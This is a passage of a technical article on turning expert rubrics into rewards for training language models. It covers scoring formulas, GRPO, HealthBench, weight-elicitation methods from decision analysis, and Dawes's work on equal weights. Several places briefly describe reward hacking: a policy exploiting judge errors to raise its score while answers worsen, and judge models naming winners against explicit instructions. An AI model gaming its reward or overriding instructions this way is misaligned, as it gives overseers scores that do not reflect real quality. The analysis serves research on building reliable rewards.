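# Building trustworthy rubric-based rewards from expert judgments

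## How expert judgments become a training reward

A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer to a given question, with each criterion assigned a number of points. AI developers use rubrics to grade language models and, increasingly since 2025, to train them. An expert, such as a physician, physicist or lawyer, writes the criteria and chooses the points, which researchers call weights. A language model acting as judge then marks whether an answer meets each criterion, and a formula turns the marks into a single score. Training adjusts a model, called the policy, to make high-scoring answers more likely.

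Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, has worked best where a program can check the result, for example by running code or comparing a sum with an answer key. Rubrics can supply a reward for tasks where no program can do this, such as advising a worried parent. An older solution is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and a separate model learns to predict their preferences. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rubrics as Rewards* that such preference models tend to latch onto surface features like length and formatting, and that they need large numbers of comparisons. Shan and Shao (2026) add in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that a single learned score is hard to interpret. With a rubric score, anyone can look up which criteria an answer met and how many points each one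 contributed.

### From marks to a score

Suppose a parent writes that their six-week-old baby has a fever and asks what to do. An expert might write the following rubric, and the policy might produce these two answers.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to seek urgent care | +10 | met | not met |
| Tells the parent to take the baby's temperature | +4 | not met | met |
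| Advises on fluids | +3 | not met | met |
| Advises on keeping the baby comfortable | +3 | not met | met |
| Advises on follow-up | +3 | not met | met |
| Recommends aspirin | −8 | not met | not met |

The last criterion describes a fault, so an answer does well by failing to meet it. Answer A contains only the urgent referral, while Answer B contains everything except the referral. A parent who follows B may check the baby's temperature at home instead of taking the baby to a doctor, as A advises.

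Two formulas for the score are in common use. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give credit for good points included and also for faults avoided, then divide by the sum of all the weights with their signs ignored:

$$R_1 = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k \;+\; \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge marks the criterion as met and 0 otherwise. The absolute values of the weights in the example sum to 31. Answer A gets 10 points for the referral and 8 for leaving out aspirin, so it scores 18/31, or 0.58. Answer B gets 13 points for its four pieces of advice and 8 for leaving out aspirin, so it scores 21/31, or 0.68.

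The other formula, which *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives as the standard choice, adds the weights with their signs and divides by the positive total alone. It then clips the result, so that anything below 0 becomes 0 and anything above 1 becomes 1:

$$R_2 = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k}\right)$$

Now A scores 10/23, or 0.43, and B scores 13/23, or 0.57. B wins again.

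In a weighted sum, the weights determine how much of one criterion makes up for the lack of another. A weight of 10 for the referral makes it worth exactly as much as the thermometer, the fluids and the comfort together (4 + 3 + 3), so adding follow-up advice is enough to outweigh it. An expert who wrote +10 to mean "by far the most important thing here" may never have agreed to that trade-off. A would have won if the expert had written +14 instead.

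For any one rubric, the numerator of the first formula equals the numerator of the second plus a constant, here the 8 points for aspirin. Both formulas therefore rank the answers to a prompt in the same order, except where clipping creates ties. For example, a blank answer scores 8/31 under the first formula, while an answer that only gives the dangerous advice to take aspirin scores 0. Under the second formula, the blank answer scores 0 and the aspirin answer scores −8/23, which clipping raises to 0, so the two answers tie.

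Papers also differ in where they clip scores. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) clips the score of each answer, so a harmful answer scores no lower than an empty one. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) lets single scores go negative and clips only the average over all conversations, so a harmful answer lowers the average.

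Some rubrics have no weights. In *RubricArmor* (2026), the reward is the share of criteria that an answer meets. If the expert rewords the aspirin item as "does not recommend aspirin", A meets two of the six criteria and B meets five, so B's lead grows.

### From a score to a changed model

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token and draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can yield different answers. Each answer the policy produces during training is a rollout. Reinforcement learning scores the rollouts, then adjusts the model's parameters to make the token choices in the better ones more probable and those in the worse ones less probable.

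Better than what? A score of 0.57 might be excellent for one prompt and poor for another. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems, answers by comparing each rollout with the others for the same prompt. The procedure samples a group of rollouts, scores them all, and computes for each one an advantage:

$$\text{advantage} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{average score of the group}}{\text{standard deviation of the group's scores}}$$

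Every token in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely. A cap limits how far one update can push the probabilities, and a penalty helps keep the policy close to a reference copy of itself. The previous standard method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second model, typically of similar size, to estimate how good an answer to expect. GRPO uses the group average instead, so it doesn't need the second model. Group sizes vary, from 64 rollouts per prompt in *DeepSeekMath* to 16 in *Rubrics as Rewards* and 8 in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*.

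Suppose the policy produces four rollouts for the parent's question: A, B, a third that covers temperature and fluids (7 points), and a fourth that covers fluids and comfort (6 points). The average is 9 points and the standard deviation is about 2.7. B's advantage is +1.46 and A's is +0.37, so training reinforces B, which lacks the referral, four times as strongly as A, which includes it. The choice of formula makes no difference here because, when nothing is clipped, the formulas differ only by a constant and a scale factor, and GRPO removes both.

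The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that the advantage reflects only how a completion compares with the others in its group, so the outcome depends on what those others are. If a complete answer worth all 23 points replaces the fourth rollout, the average rises to 13.25. A and B both fall below it, and training favors the complete answer. The misjudgment between A and B does the most damage while the policy rarely gives the referral and the rest in the same answer.

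The aspirin criterion has no influence in either group because no rollout recommends aspirin. It contributes the same amount to every score, so it cancels out when GRPO subtracts the average. The expert assigned it −8, but its effective weight, meaning its influence on differences in score, is zero until some rollout makes the mistake. Any criterion that every rollout meets also cancels out.

The judge's errors also pass through this chain. If the judge credits A with advice on taking the temperature that A never gave, A rises from 10 points to 14 and overtakes B. This error happens to favor the better answer, but another could just as easily favor the worse one. *MetaRubric* (2026) documents cases of such "vacuous credit", where the judge awards points for information missing from the answer, and finds that correcting a wrong award can reverse the sign of an answer's GRPO advantage.

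### HealthBench

Much of the evidence on rubric-based rewards comes from medicine, and most of that from HealthBench, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025. It contains 5,000 health conversations, some with members of the public and some with clinicians. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that 262 physicians helped build HealthBench and that its rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion has a weight from −10 to +10. One of the prompts, "My baby has a fever," is close to the parent's question above.

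OpenAI's GPT-4.1 serves as the judge. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that its accuracy against physicians' marks is a macro F1 of 0.709, where 1 is perfect and met and unmet criteria count equally. Physicians agree with one another about as well, and they split on 22.5% of the cases that more than one of them graded. HealthBench also has 34 consensus criteria that several physicians endorsed and that recur across conversations. Researchers can keep these out of the training reward and test the finished model on them.

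HealthBench scores are useful for comparisons but hard to interpret as grades. Zheng and colleagues built a similar Chinese benchmark with 30 equally weighted criteria per case. Physicians at leading hospitals wrote answers to 285 of the cases, and other physicians graded them. The answers met an average of 10.2 of the 30 criteria. The average is probably low because the criteria list more things worth mentioning than a busy expert would try to cover, not because the doctors gave bad advice two-thirds of the time. Zheng and colleagues also concede that equal weights do not capture how much more serious some clinical errors are than others.

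Long answers have an advantage on a rubric-based test because each extra remark is another chance to meet a criterion. HealthBench Professional, a newer benchmark of 525 cases from clinicians, adjusts for length, and *InclusionMed* (2026) applies this adjustment to each response before averaging.

HealthBench was built as a test, but its rubrics can serve directly as a reward. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025) describes a model trained on them with GRPO. The reward is the points from the criteria a response meets, divided by the total positive points available. The policy is also its own judge, with the version from before each update scoring the new rollouts.

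### Rubrics as Rewards

*Rubrics as Rewards*, a paper from the data company Scale AI, gave the method its usual name. Gunjal and colleagues published it in July 2025, revised it in October, and presented it at the ICLR conference in 2026. Human-written rubrics were scarce, so they had language models write the rubrics, using GPT-4o for about 20,000 medical prompts and o3-mini for about 20,000 science prompts. They gave the model a reference answer for each prompt, as a stand-in for expert guidance, and told it to write between 7 and 20 criteria. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria.

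Each criterion has one of four labels. In the medical set, 31% are Essential, 34% Important, 22% Optional and 13% Pitfall, which marks a common mistake. The model that generated the criteria also proposed a weight of 5 for an essential criterion, 3 or 4 for an important one, 1 or 2 for an optional one, and −1 or −2 for a pitfall. For training, Gunjal and colleagues replaced these with 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for pitfall criteria. Ignoring sign, a pitfall's weight rose from at most two-fifths of an essential criterion's to nine-tenths. They explain that pitfalls use positive wording ("The response avoids misinformation"), so meeting one adds to the score. But the sample pitfall in their appendix begins "Does not mention", which describes the mistake itself. Unless someone reworded it before training, a positive weight would reward the omission.

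The sample concerns a patient with severe acidosis, whose full correction would take 780 units of sodium bicarbonate. The safe course is to give only about 150 in the first four hours. Stating that dose is an essential criterion, which the instructions to the generating model define as one where, "if missing, the response is invalid". But the reward is a sum of label weights, so an answer that meets every criterion except the safe dose only loses points and still scores 4.3 out of 5.3, or 81%.

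Gunjal and colleagues compared two ways of combining the criteria. In explicit aggregation, the judge marks each criterion separately, and the reward is a weighted average of the marks. In implicit aggregation, the judge sees the whole list with its labels and gives the answer one overall rating from 1 to 10, which the researchers rescale to between 0 and 1. The implicit method doesn't require anyone to choose numerical weights, but there is no way to see what weights the judge in effect applied.

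The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and the judge was GPT-4o-mini. For comparison, the researchers trained versions of the same policy without a tailored rubric. One used the judge's unguided rating from 1 to 10, another used a rating against the reference answer, and another used a fixed list of four general criteria, such as being concise and free of factual errors. Implicit aggregation did best overall. Compared with the unguided rating, it produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. It only slightly beat the rating against a reference answer. Explicit aggregation beat the untrained model but did worse than implicit aggregation, and Gunjal and colleagues call fixed weighted sums potentially "brittle". The general criteria did poorly because they omitted what each prompt required.

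The larger gain, on HealthBench, is less convincing because GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and evaluation. A policy that learned to exploit the judge's errors in training would also have scored higher in the evaluation. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is smaller but more independent of the judge, since those questions have fixed answers.

In a further experiment, the researchers trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others. They had physicians' rubrics for these prompts, so they could compare them directly with rubrics from a model. All three rubric rows in the table use implicit aggregation.

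| What the policy trained on | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Expert answers to imitate, no reward | 20.4% |
| Rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Rating from 1 to 10 against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

The weakest rubric variant beat the rating against a reference answer by 0.3 points, though Gunjal and colleagues write that it "significantly surpasses" that rating. A good reference answer made a larger difference, adding 3.9 points when a model used it to write the rubrics. Those rubrics trained the policy about as well as the physicians' did.

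The researchers also removed parts of the rubric to see what each contributed. The full version scored 37.2%. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%, while dropping the pitfalls left it at 37.2%. Dropping the importance labels raised it to 38.8%, the best result of the four. The scores have no error bars, and the gap may well be noise, since the researchers themselves describe "minimal performance differences". Still, the experiment provides no evidence that telling the judge which criteria matter most produced a better model.

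To test whether rubrics help model judges, Gunjal and colleagues took 3,027 clinician-approved answers and had a model write a worse version of each. Judges of every size picked the better answer more often when they had the rubric, and the smallest judges improved most. The advantage carried over into training, where a policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter judge scored 26.7% with rubrics and 22.0% without them.

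### Where distortion can enter

Errors can enter at three stages between an expert's judgment and a trained model. First, the weights an expert gives may depend on how the question is worded or how finely the list of criteria is divided. Second, experts may give conflicting criteria, weights or marks, and whoever builds the rubric has to combine them. Third, training reinforces whatever scores well. If the score doesn't accurately reflect the quality of an answer, training can raise the reward while answers stay the same or get worse, which researchers call reward hacking.

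There are four main views on how to turn criteria into a reward. The first is that weights deserve more care, and that experts should state explicitly how much of one good they would give up for another. The second, more skeptical view is that fine distinctions between weights are mostly noise, and that equal weights or a few coarse labels work as well with less effort. The third is that no choice of weights is enough if scores are simply added, because advice on fluids can then make up for a missing referral, and that some criteria should therefore earn credit only when they are met together. The fourth is that the right reward changes as the policy improves. Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, keep the human weights for evaluation but shift the emphasis in training toward the criteria that the current policy can still learn from.

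## The case for eliciting weights with care

Decision analysts help people choose between options that serve several goals, such as sites for a power plant that differ in cost and safety. They treat a weight as a trade-off between one good and another, while rubric writers usually treat it as a rating of importance. The rubric writers for *PanCanBench* (2026), a benchmark on pancreatic cancer, gave each criterion up to 10 points according to its clinical and informational "importance". *GAPS* (2025), another medical benchmark, criticizes the weights in HealthBench because the people who set them gave no "transparent rationale for why one element is prioritized over another".

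### The additive value model

The standard model in decision analysis computes the value of an option $x$, here an answer, as a sum:

$$v(x) = \sum_k w_k\, v_k(x_k), \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1$$

Here $x_k$ is the answer's performance on criterion $k$, and $v_k$ converts that performance into a number from 0 (the worst level under consideration) to 1 (the best). If every criterion is either met or not met, $v_k$ is either 0 or 1, and the model becomes the rubric score $R_1$ from the previous section.

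Because every $v_k$ runs from 0 to 1, the weight $w_k$ is the value of going from worst to best on criterion $k$. It has no meaning until someone defines worst and best. Suppose a family buying a car considers safety more important than price. If all the cars on its list have nearly the same safety rating but their prices differ by $10,000, price should get the larger weight. If a car with terrible crash results joins the list, the weight on safety should rise, even though the family's values haven't changed.

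Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, who set out this theory in 1976, called the weights "scaling constants" to avoid confusion. *The Concept of Weight in Judgment and Decision Making* (Shanteau, 1980) quotes their warning that these constants "do not indicate the relative importance of the attributes". Yet most of the psychological approaches Shanteau reviews define weight as relative importance. Parnell and Trainor (2009) observe that many analysts who don't know the theory do the same. Fischer (1995) found that people's direct ratings of importance did not change with the range.

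A yes-or-no criterion also has a range, because some failures are worse than others. An answer that fails to tell the parent to seek urgent care might say nothing about it, or it might tell the parent to wait until Monday. An expert who pictures the second failure should give the criterion a larger weight than one who pictures the first.

Adding values together is justified only if the expert's preferences satisfy a condition called mutual preferential independence. This means that when two answers differ on some criteria and match on the rest, which one the expert prefers doesn't depend on how they score on the matching criteria. With at least three continuously varying criteria and some technical assumptions, this condition guarantees that an additive model fits the expert's preferences. For yes-or-no criteria, the condition is still necessary but doesn't always guarantee that suitable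 weights exist.

The infant rubric may well violate this condition. If an answer includes the urgent referral, advice on keeping the baby comfortable makes it slightly better. Without the referral, the same advice makes the answer worse because it could encourage the parent to stay at home, so no single weight for comfort fits both cases.

Analysts can check for such problems by asking stakeholders. In *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* (2026), researchers interviewed 11 stakeholders individually about a strategic decision. They elicited weights, asked how far a good result on one objective could compensate for a bad result on another, and used a simplified test of whether the stakeholders accepted the independence conditions.

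### Direct ratings, swings and ranks

The quickest way to get weights is direct rating, in which an expert gives each criterion a number for its importance and the analyst divides each number by the total. The written points in the infant rubric are direct ratings. In point allocation, the expert distributes a fixed total, usually 100 points, so giving more to one criterion means taking points from another. Neither method specifies what range of performance on each criterion the expert should consider.

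Swing weighting asks the expert to value the change from worst to best on each criterion. The analyst first describes an answer that is as bad as possible on every criterion. For the feverish baby, that answer recommends aspirin and leaves out all five pieces of good advice. The expert then chooses the criterion they would most like to move from worst to best. This change, or swing, gets 100 points. The expert picks the next most valuable swing, rates it as a percentage of the first, and continues down the list.

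A pediatrician might add the urgent referral first, for 100 points. Removing the aspirin recommendation comes next, at 60, because aspirin can cause Reye's syndrome, a rare but dangerous illness, in children. Taking the temperature gets 16, follow-up 10, fluids 8 and comfort 6. Dividing each item's points by the total of 200 gives the weights. These numbers are invented but plausible answers to the question.

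Experts often find it easier to rank swings than to put numbers on them. Ward Edwards and Hutton Barron proposed in 1994 that analysts could then use rank-order centroid weights. Many sets of weights fit any given ranking, and this method takes the one at the center of them all. With $K$ criteria, the criterion ranked $k$ gets

$$w_k = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=k}^{K}\frac{1}{i}$$

The formula averages $K$ extreme cases. In the first, the top criterion has all the weight. In the second, the top two share it equally, and so on until all $K$ have equal weights. Every set of weights that fits the ranking is a mixture of these cases. For six criteria, the top weight is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6)/6, or 0.408.

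The table applies both methods to the infant rubric, using the pediatrician's order for the ranks. It also shows the written points as shares of their total of 31. The last two rows give scores for the earlier answers A, which contains only the referral, and B, which contains everything else.

| Criterion | Written points | Swing weights | Rank-order centroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent referral | 0.323 | 0.50 | 0.408 |
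| No aspirin recommendation | 0.258 | 0.30 | 0.242 |
| Temperature | 0.129 | 0.08 | 0.158 |
| Follow-up | 0.097 | 0.05 | 0.103 |
| Fluids | 0.097 | 0.04 | 0.061 |
| Comfort | 0.097 | 0.03 | 0.028 |
| **Score of Answer A** | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| **Score of Answer B** | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

A now wins under both methods. Neither answer recommends aspirin, so the result depends on whether the referral outweighs the other four pieces of advice combined. With swing weights it does, by 0.50 to 0.20. The pediatrician couldn't have expressed this view exactly with the written points, because on a whole-number scale from 1 to 10 the smallest weight is at least a tenth of the largest, and the pediatrician values comfort at 6% of the referral.

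The centroid result is much less secure. If the rubric's author adds a seventh criterion at the bottom of the ranking, such as advising the parent to write down the baby's symptoms, and B meets it, the top weight falls to 0.370 and B wins by 0.63 to 0.60. Giving the new criterion a swing weight of 2 or 3 points instead would have changed almost nothing. Ranks give only the order of the criteria, so the gaps between the weights come from the formula's assumptions.

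In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) avoid the assumption by keeping every set of weights that fits what the expert has said. They declare a winner only if the same answer wins under all of them. With the pediatrician's ranking alone, A's lead over B could be anything from −0.5, when all six weights are equal, to +1, when the referral has all the weight, so the ranking does not determine the winner. The expert can narrow the possibilities by comparing concrete answers. If the expert says A is better than B, that rules out every set of weights in which the referral is worth less than the four minor items together, and it may also settle other comparisons.

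If the expert doesn't specify the trade-offs between criteria, a language model may supply its own. Pan and colleagues gave six open models the exact results of comparisons on five criteria and told them not to name a winner when each answer was better on something. The models named one anyway in 9% to 81% of 1,345 such conflicts. In all 577 cases where a model picked the same answer in both presentation orders, it picked the one that won on more criteria, which amounts to weighting the criteria equally. Models with reasoning turned on broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgments. But when the rubric didn't specify trade-offs and the model had to read the answers rather than being given the comparison results, even GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 29.8% of 400 conflicts without stating the trade-off it relied on.

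Stating trade-offs helped only modestly on HUMAINE, a dataset of human ratings. Limits on the weights let Pan and colleagues decide a further 2.5% of comparisons. Of these decisions, 3.9% went against the rater's overall preference, compared with 0.9% of decisions where one answer was at least as good on every criterion and better on some.

### Pairwise comparisons and the eigenvector

Thomas Saaty's analytic hierarchy process, from the 1970s, derives weights by comparing criteria in pairs. For each pair, the expert says how many times more important one criterion is than the other, usually on a scale from 1 to 9. The answers fill a matrix in which $a_{ij}$ is the importance of criterion $i$ relative to criterion $j$, and $a_{ji}$ is $1/a_{ij}$. Six criteria require 15 comparisons, and the 11 criteria of a typical HealthBench rubric require 55.

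Suppose the pediatrician says that the referral is 5 times as important as temperature, temperature is 2 times as important as fluids, and the referral is 7 times as important as fluids. The first two answers imply that the last ratio should be 10, so no weights can match all three. Saaty's solution is to take the principal eigenvector of the matrix, which is the set of weights $w$ satisfying

$$A w = \lambda_{\max} w$$

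where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue. Here the weights are 0.740, 0.167 and 0.094. They spread the disagreement over all three comparisons, changing the ratios to about 4.4, 1.8 and 7.9.

If the comparisons agree perfectly, $\lambda_{\max}$ equals the number of criteria, $K$. Otherwise it is larger. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, give Saaty's two measures of the excess:

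$$CI = \frac{\lambda_{\max}-K}{K-1}, \qquad CR = \frac{CI}{RI_K}$$

$CI$ is the consistency index and $RI_K$ is its average for random matrices of the same size, so the consistency ratio, $CR$, compares the expert's contradictions with those of someone answering at random. Analysts usually ask the expert to reconsider if $CR$ exceeds 0.1. The pediatrician's $\lambda_{\max}$ is 3.014, so $CI$ is 0.007 and $CR$ is about 0.01, which is very consistent. If the pediatrician had instead rated the referral 3 times as important as temperature, temperature 3 times as important as fluids, and fluids 3 times as important as the referral, $CR$ would be about 1.15, which is worse than the average for random answers.

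A low consistency ratio doesn't make the weights right, because an expert can be consistent about a vague notion of importance. Saaty's usual question leaves out the range from worst to best on each criterion. An analyst can fix this by asking how many times as much a swing from worst to best matters on one criterion as on another.

Yang and colleagues use a language model to compare the criteria, then use the resulting weights in rubric-based training. The model only picks which criterion matters more, and every clear preference enters the matrix as the same fixed ratio. This makes the task easier but produces some inconsistency even when the judgments put the criteria in a sensible order. Suppose the ratio is 2, and the model ranks the referral above temperature and temperature above fluids. The referral should then have 4 times the weight of fluids, but the matrix entry for that pair is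 also 2. Yang and colleagues therefore use $CR$ only as a relative measure of contradiction. They also warn that the model may lack the knowledge to rank criteria in specialized fields such as healthcare, where they suggest adding experts' comparisons.

The best-known objection to Saaty's method is rank reversal, which Valerie Belton and Tony Gear demonstrated in 1983. In its original form, the method also compares the options in pairs and gives each one a share of every criterion, with the shares adding up to 1. Suppose two answers, P and Q, are compared on three equally weighted criteria. Q is 9 times as good as P on the first, P is 9 times as good as Q on the second, and Q leads by 9 to 8 on the third. Q wins by 0.51 to 0.49. If an exact copy of Q is then added, Q splits its share of the first criterion with the copy and drops from 0.90 to 0.47, while P drops only from 0.90 to 0.82 on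 the second. P now beats Q by 0.39 to 0.30, although neither answer has changed.

Critics say this shows that the weights and the scores don't fit together, because adding an option changes the unit in which the method measures each criterion, and the weights should change too but stay fixed. Saaty replied that some reversals are reasonable, since a copy can make an option less special, as when someone else arrives at a party in the same hat. He also offered a revised procedure, called the ideal mode, which divides each score by the best score on that criterion rather than by the total. Q then wins by 0.70 to 0.67 with or without the copy. But a new option can still change the order if it sets a new best score on a criterion.

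The objection mostly doesn't apply to rubric scoring. Yang and colleagues use the eigenvector only to weight the criteria, and the judge scores each answer separately, so adding an answer cannot change the other scores. But if the comparisons are inconsistent, adding a criterion to the matrix can still change the order of the existing weights.

### Inferring weights from overall judgments

Another approach never asks experts for weights. In policy capturing, an expert rates whole answers, and the analyst works out which weights best explain the ratings. ("Policy" here means the expert's way of judging, not a model in training.) Shanteau traces the method to the psychologist Egon Brunswik and describes its usual tool, multiple regression. For a rubric, the equation would be

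$$Y_j = b_0 + \sum_k b_k\, g_{jk} + e_j$$

where $Y_j$ is the expert's rating of answer $j$, $g_{jk}$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $e_j$ is the part of the rating that the criteria leave unexplained. The coefficient $b_k$ estimates how much the rating rises when an answer meets criterion $k$ and everything else stays the same. Dividing the coefficients by their total gives weights.

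To apply this to the feverish baby, an analyst might ask the pediatrician to rate 40 answers from 0 to 100. The analyst would need to choose the answers carefully. If advice on temperature and fluids always appeared together, regression couldn't separate their effects, and if no answer recommended aspirin, it couldn't estimate a weight for aspirin. The pediatrician's biases would also affect the weights. If she preferred long answers, and those answers happened to meet more criteria, the regression would credit the criteria for the effect of length.

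Regression can recover the weights of criteria well when graders add up points. In *Autorubric* (2026), researchers had students' total marks on four exam questions and a record of which criteria each student met, but not the points per criterion. Regression recovered values close to whole numbers and explained at least 98.5% of the variation in marks on three questions. It explained only 54% on the fourth, where graders had given 13 students full marks for a correct response without checking off the individual criteria. Experts' overall judgments of medical answers may well resemble the grading of that question more than the grading of the other three.

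An expert's overall judgments can also suggest which criteria to write. *JudgeProfile* (2026) fits weights for 87 attributes to a set of verdicts, keeps the six attributes with the largest weights in absolute value, and turns them into a rubric. Using the six fitted weights directly worked better than giving a model the written rubric, by 1.75 to 2.80 percentage points across three models, so putting the preferences into words evidently lost some information.

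Indirect methods may also reduce bias. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) found in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement* that weights derived from overall judgments were somewhat less prone to splitting bias, the tendency of an objective to gain weight when it is listed in more detail.

In September 2026, Meta researchers announced a method that looks like a modern form of policy capturing. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) call it reinforcement learning from expert-aligned rubrics. They remove a section from a good computer science paper, have a model write a replacement, and assume that the expert's original is better. A language model then writes a rubric for judging the section. Another model repeatedly revises the instructions for writing rubrics to make the original outscore the replacement by as much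 as possible.

The procedure learns from what experts wrote and uses no expert ratings, whereas policy capturing regresses experts' ratings on criteria. It also learns instructions for writing rubrics rather than weights for a fixed list of criteria. It is still related to policy capturing because both assume that experts' behavior may reveal standards they would not state if asked.

When Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 and Opus 4.8 whether an expert's section or a machine-written one was better, the models preferred the machine-written section in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons. With an ordinary model-written rubric, the machine-written section won every time. Such rubrics listed the paper's claims, methods and results, so they rewarded a section that restated the whole paper and penalized the expert for deliberately leaving things out. The revised rubrics instead rewarded selection and economy.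 On five papers set aside for validation, the experts went from an average of 4.2 points behind to 2.76 points ahead.

Almost any difference between human and machine text, even a superficial one, would widen this gap. Li and colleagues told the optimizing model to avoid "superficial tells", then checked whether the rubrics could distinguish good human writing from bad. High-quality papers outscored GPT-5.6 by 1.39 points, medium-quality papers by 0.95 and low-quality papers by 0.37. The trend suggests that the rubrics measure quality to some extent. But even the low-quality papers outscored GPT-5.6, which could mean that the rubrics also reward text for sounding human.

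Li and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-27B on these rubrics, with two rounds for paper sections and one each for stories and Wikipedia articles. In blind comparisons, they preferred the trained model's sections for their own papers to the original model's by 16 to 2, and its stories by 19 to 1. These tests were small and run by the method's inventors. Because they compared the trained model with the original, they don't show how much of the gain came from aligning the rubrics with experts. Training on ordinary rubrics might have helped too. On Wikipedia articles, the rubric score rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, on a scale where human writing scores 10.

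### What would change in rubric writing

A decision analyst would ask how much meeting each criterion would improve an answer, rather than how important the criterion is from 1 to 10. The rubric's author would first describe the worst answer the model might realistically give to the prompt and how meeting each criterion would change it. The expert would then choose the most valuable improvement and rate the others against it. For the feverish baby, the question might be, "If adding the urgent referral is worth 100, how much is it worth to add advice on fluids instead?"

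The next step would be to test the weights on a few pairs of answers, such as A and B, chosen to expose bad trade-offs. If the written points favor B and the expert disagrees, the expert can raise the weight of the referral. The expert can also be asked whether fluids and comfort are still worth the same when the referral is missing. If they aren't, the formula has to change, because no choice of weights will solve the problem.

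Each weight would also come with a reason, which would answer the complaint in *GAPS*. That paper addresses it by generating criteria automatically from clinical guidelines, so each one rests on published evidence. The evidence explains why a criterion is included, but even strong evidence for a piece of advice doesn't establish how much weight it should get relative to other advice.

The main drawback is the time it takes experts. In swing weighting, they give one number per criterion, as in direct rating, but they also have to picture the worst answer and rank the swings. Policy capturing needs dozens of ratings for each prompt, which is hardly feasible for a benchmark the size of HealthBench. Researchers could save effort by eliciting weights once for criteria that recur across conversations, such as HealthBench's consensus criteria, but even a carefully elicited weight may not transfer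 between conversations because the range changes. For example, leaving out an urgent referral can be fatal for a six-week-old with a fever but makes little difference to an adult with a cold.

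## The case for equal or coarse weights

Experts need time to set weights carefully, and research on prediction from the 1970s suggests that much of that time would be wasted. If a list contains the right criteria and each one counts in the right direction, most sets of weights rank cases in much the same order. On this view, experts should put their effort into choosing the criteria, which they can then weight equally or sort into two or three classes by importance.

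### Random weights

By the early 1970s, psychologists knew that a regression equation usually predicts an outcome better than trained professionals do from the same information. More surprisingly, they had also found that a model of a professional's own ratings, fitted by policy capturing, usually predicts the outcome better than the professional does. The common explanation was that the model preserves the expert's principles without the effects of fatigue and boredom.

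Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, tested this explanation. If models of the experts did well because they captured the experts' principles, models with random weights should do worse. Dawes had an assistant draw weights at random, fixing only their signs so that each variable counted in the right direction. They built 10,000 of these models for each data set. On average, the random models did about as well as the models of the experts, and equal weights did better still.

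Dawes and Bernard Corrigan published the comparison in 1974. The table shows the correlation between each method's predictions and the true outcome, as reported in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979). The last two columns show the results for regression weights, first on new cases and then on the cases used to fit them.

| Outcome | People | Model of the people | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, new cases | Regression, same cases |
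|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades, Illinois raters | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| The same grades, Oregon raters | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Faculty ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Values of drawn ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – | 0.97 |

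In the first study, 29 clinical psychologists diagnosed 861 patients from 11 personality test scores. In the next two, graduate students predicted the grades of 90 other students from 10 measures such as test scores and college grades. The fourth used exam scores, college grades and the selectivity of the college, and compared an admissions committee's ratings with later faculty ratings. In the last, participants looked at ellipses and learned to estimate values that experimenters had calculated from their size, shape and shade.

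Equal weights were bound to beat the average random model. Averaging thousands of random models gives nearly equal weights, and averaging several useful predictors partly cancels their errors, so the combined prediction is more accurate than the individual predictors are on average.

The five rows provide less evidence than five independent studies of experts would. The two rows on Illinois grades cover the same students, and the people predicting the grades were students, not experts. The admissions committee's figure is based on only 23 people. In the largest study, which was psychiatric, equal weights did clearly worse than regression, explaining only a little over half as much of the variation in diagnoses. Dawes estimates that regression needs 15 to 20 cases per predictor before it beats equal weights on new cases. The psychiatric study had 78 per predictor, and the Illinois study had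 9.

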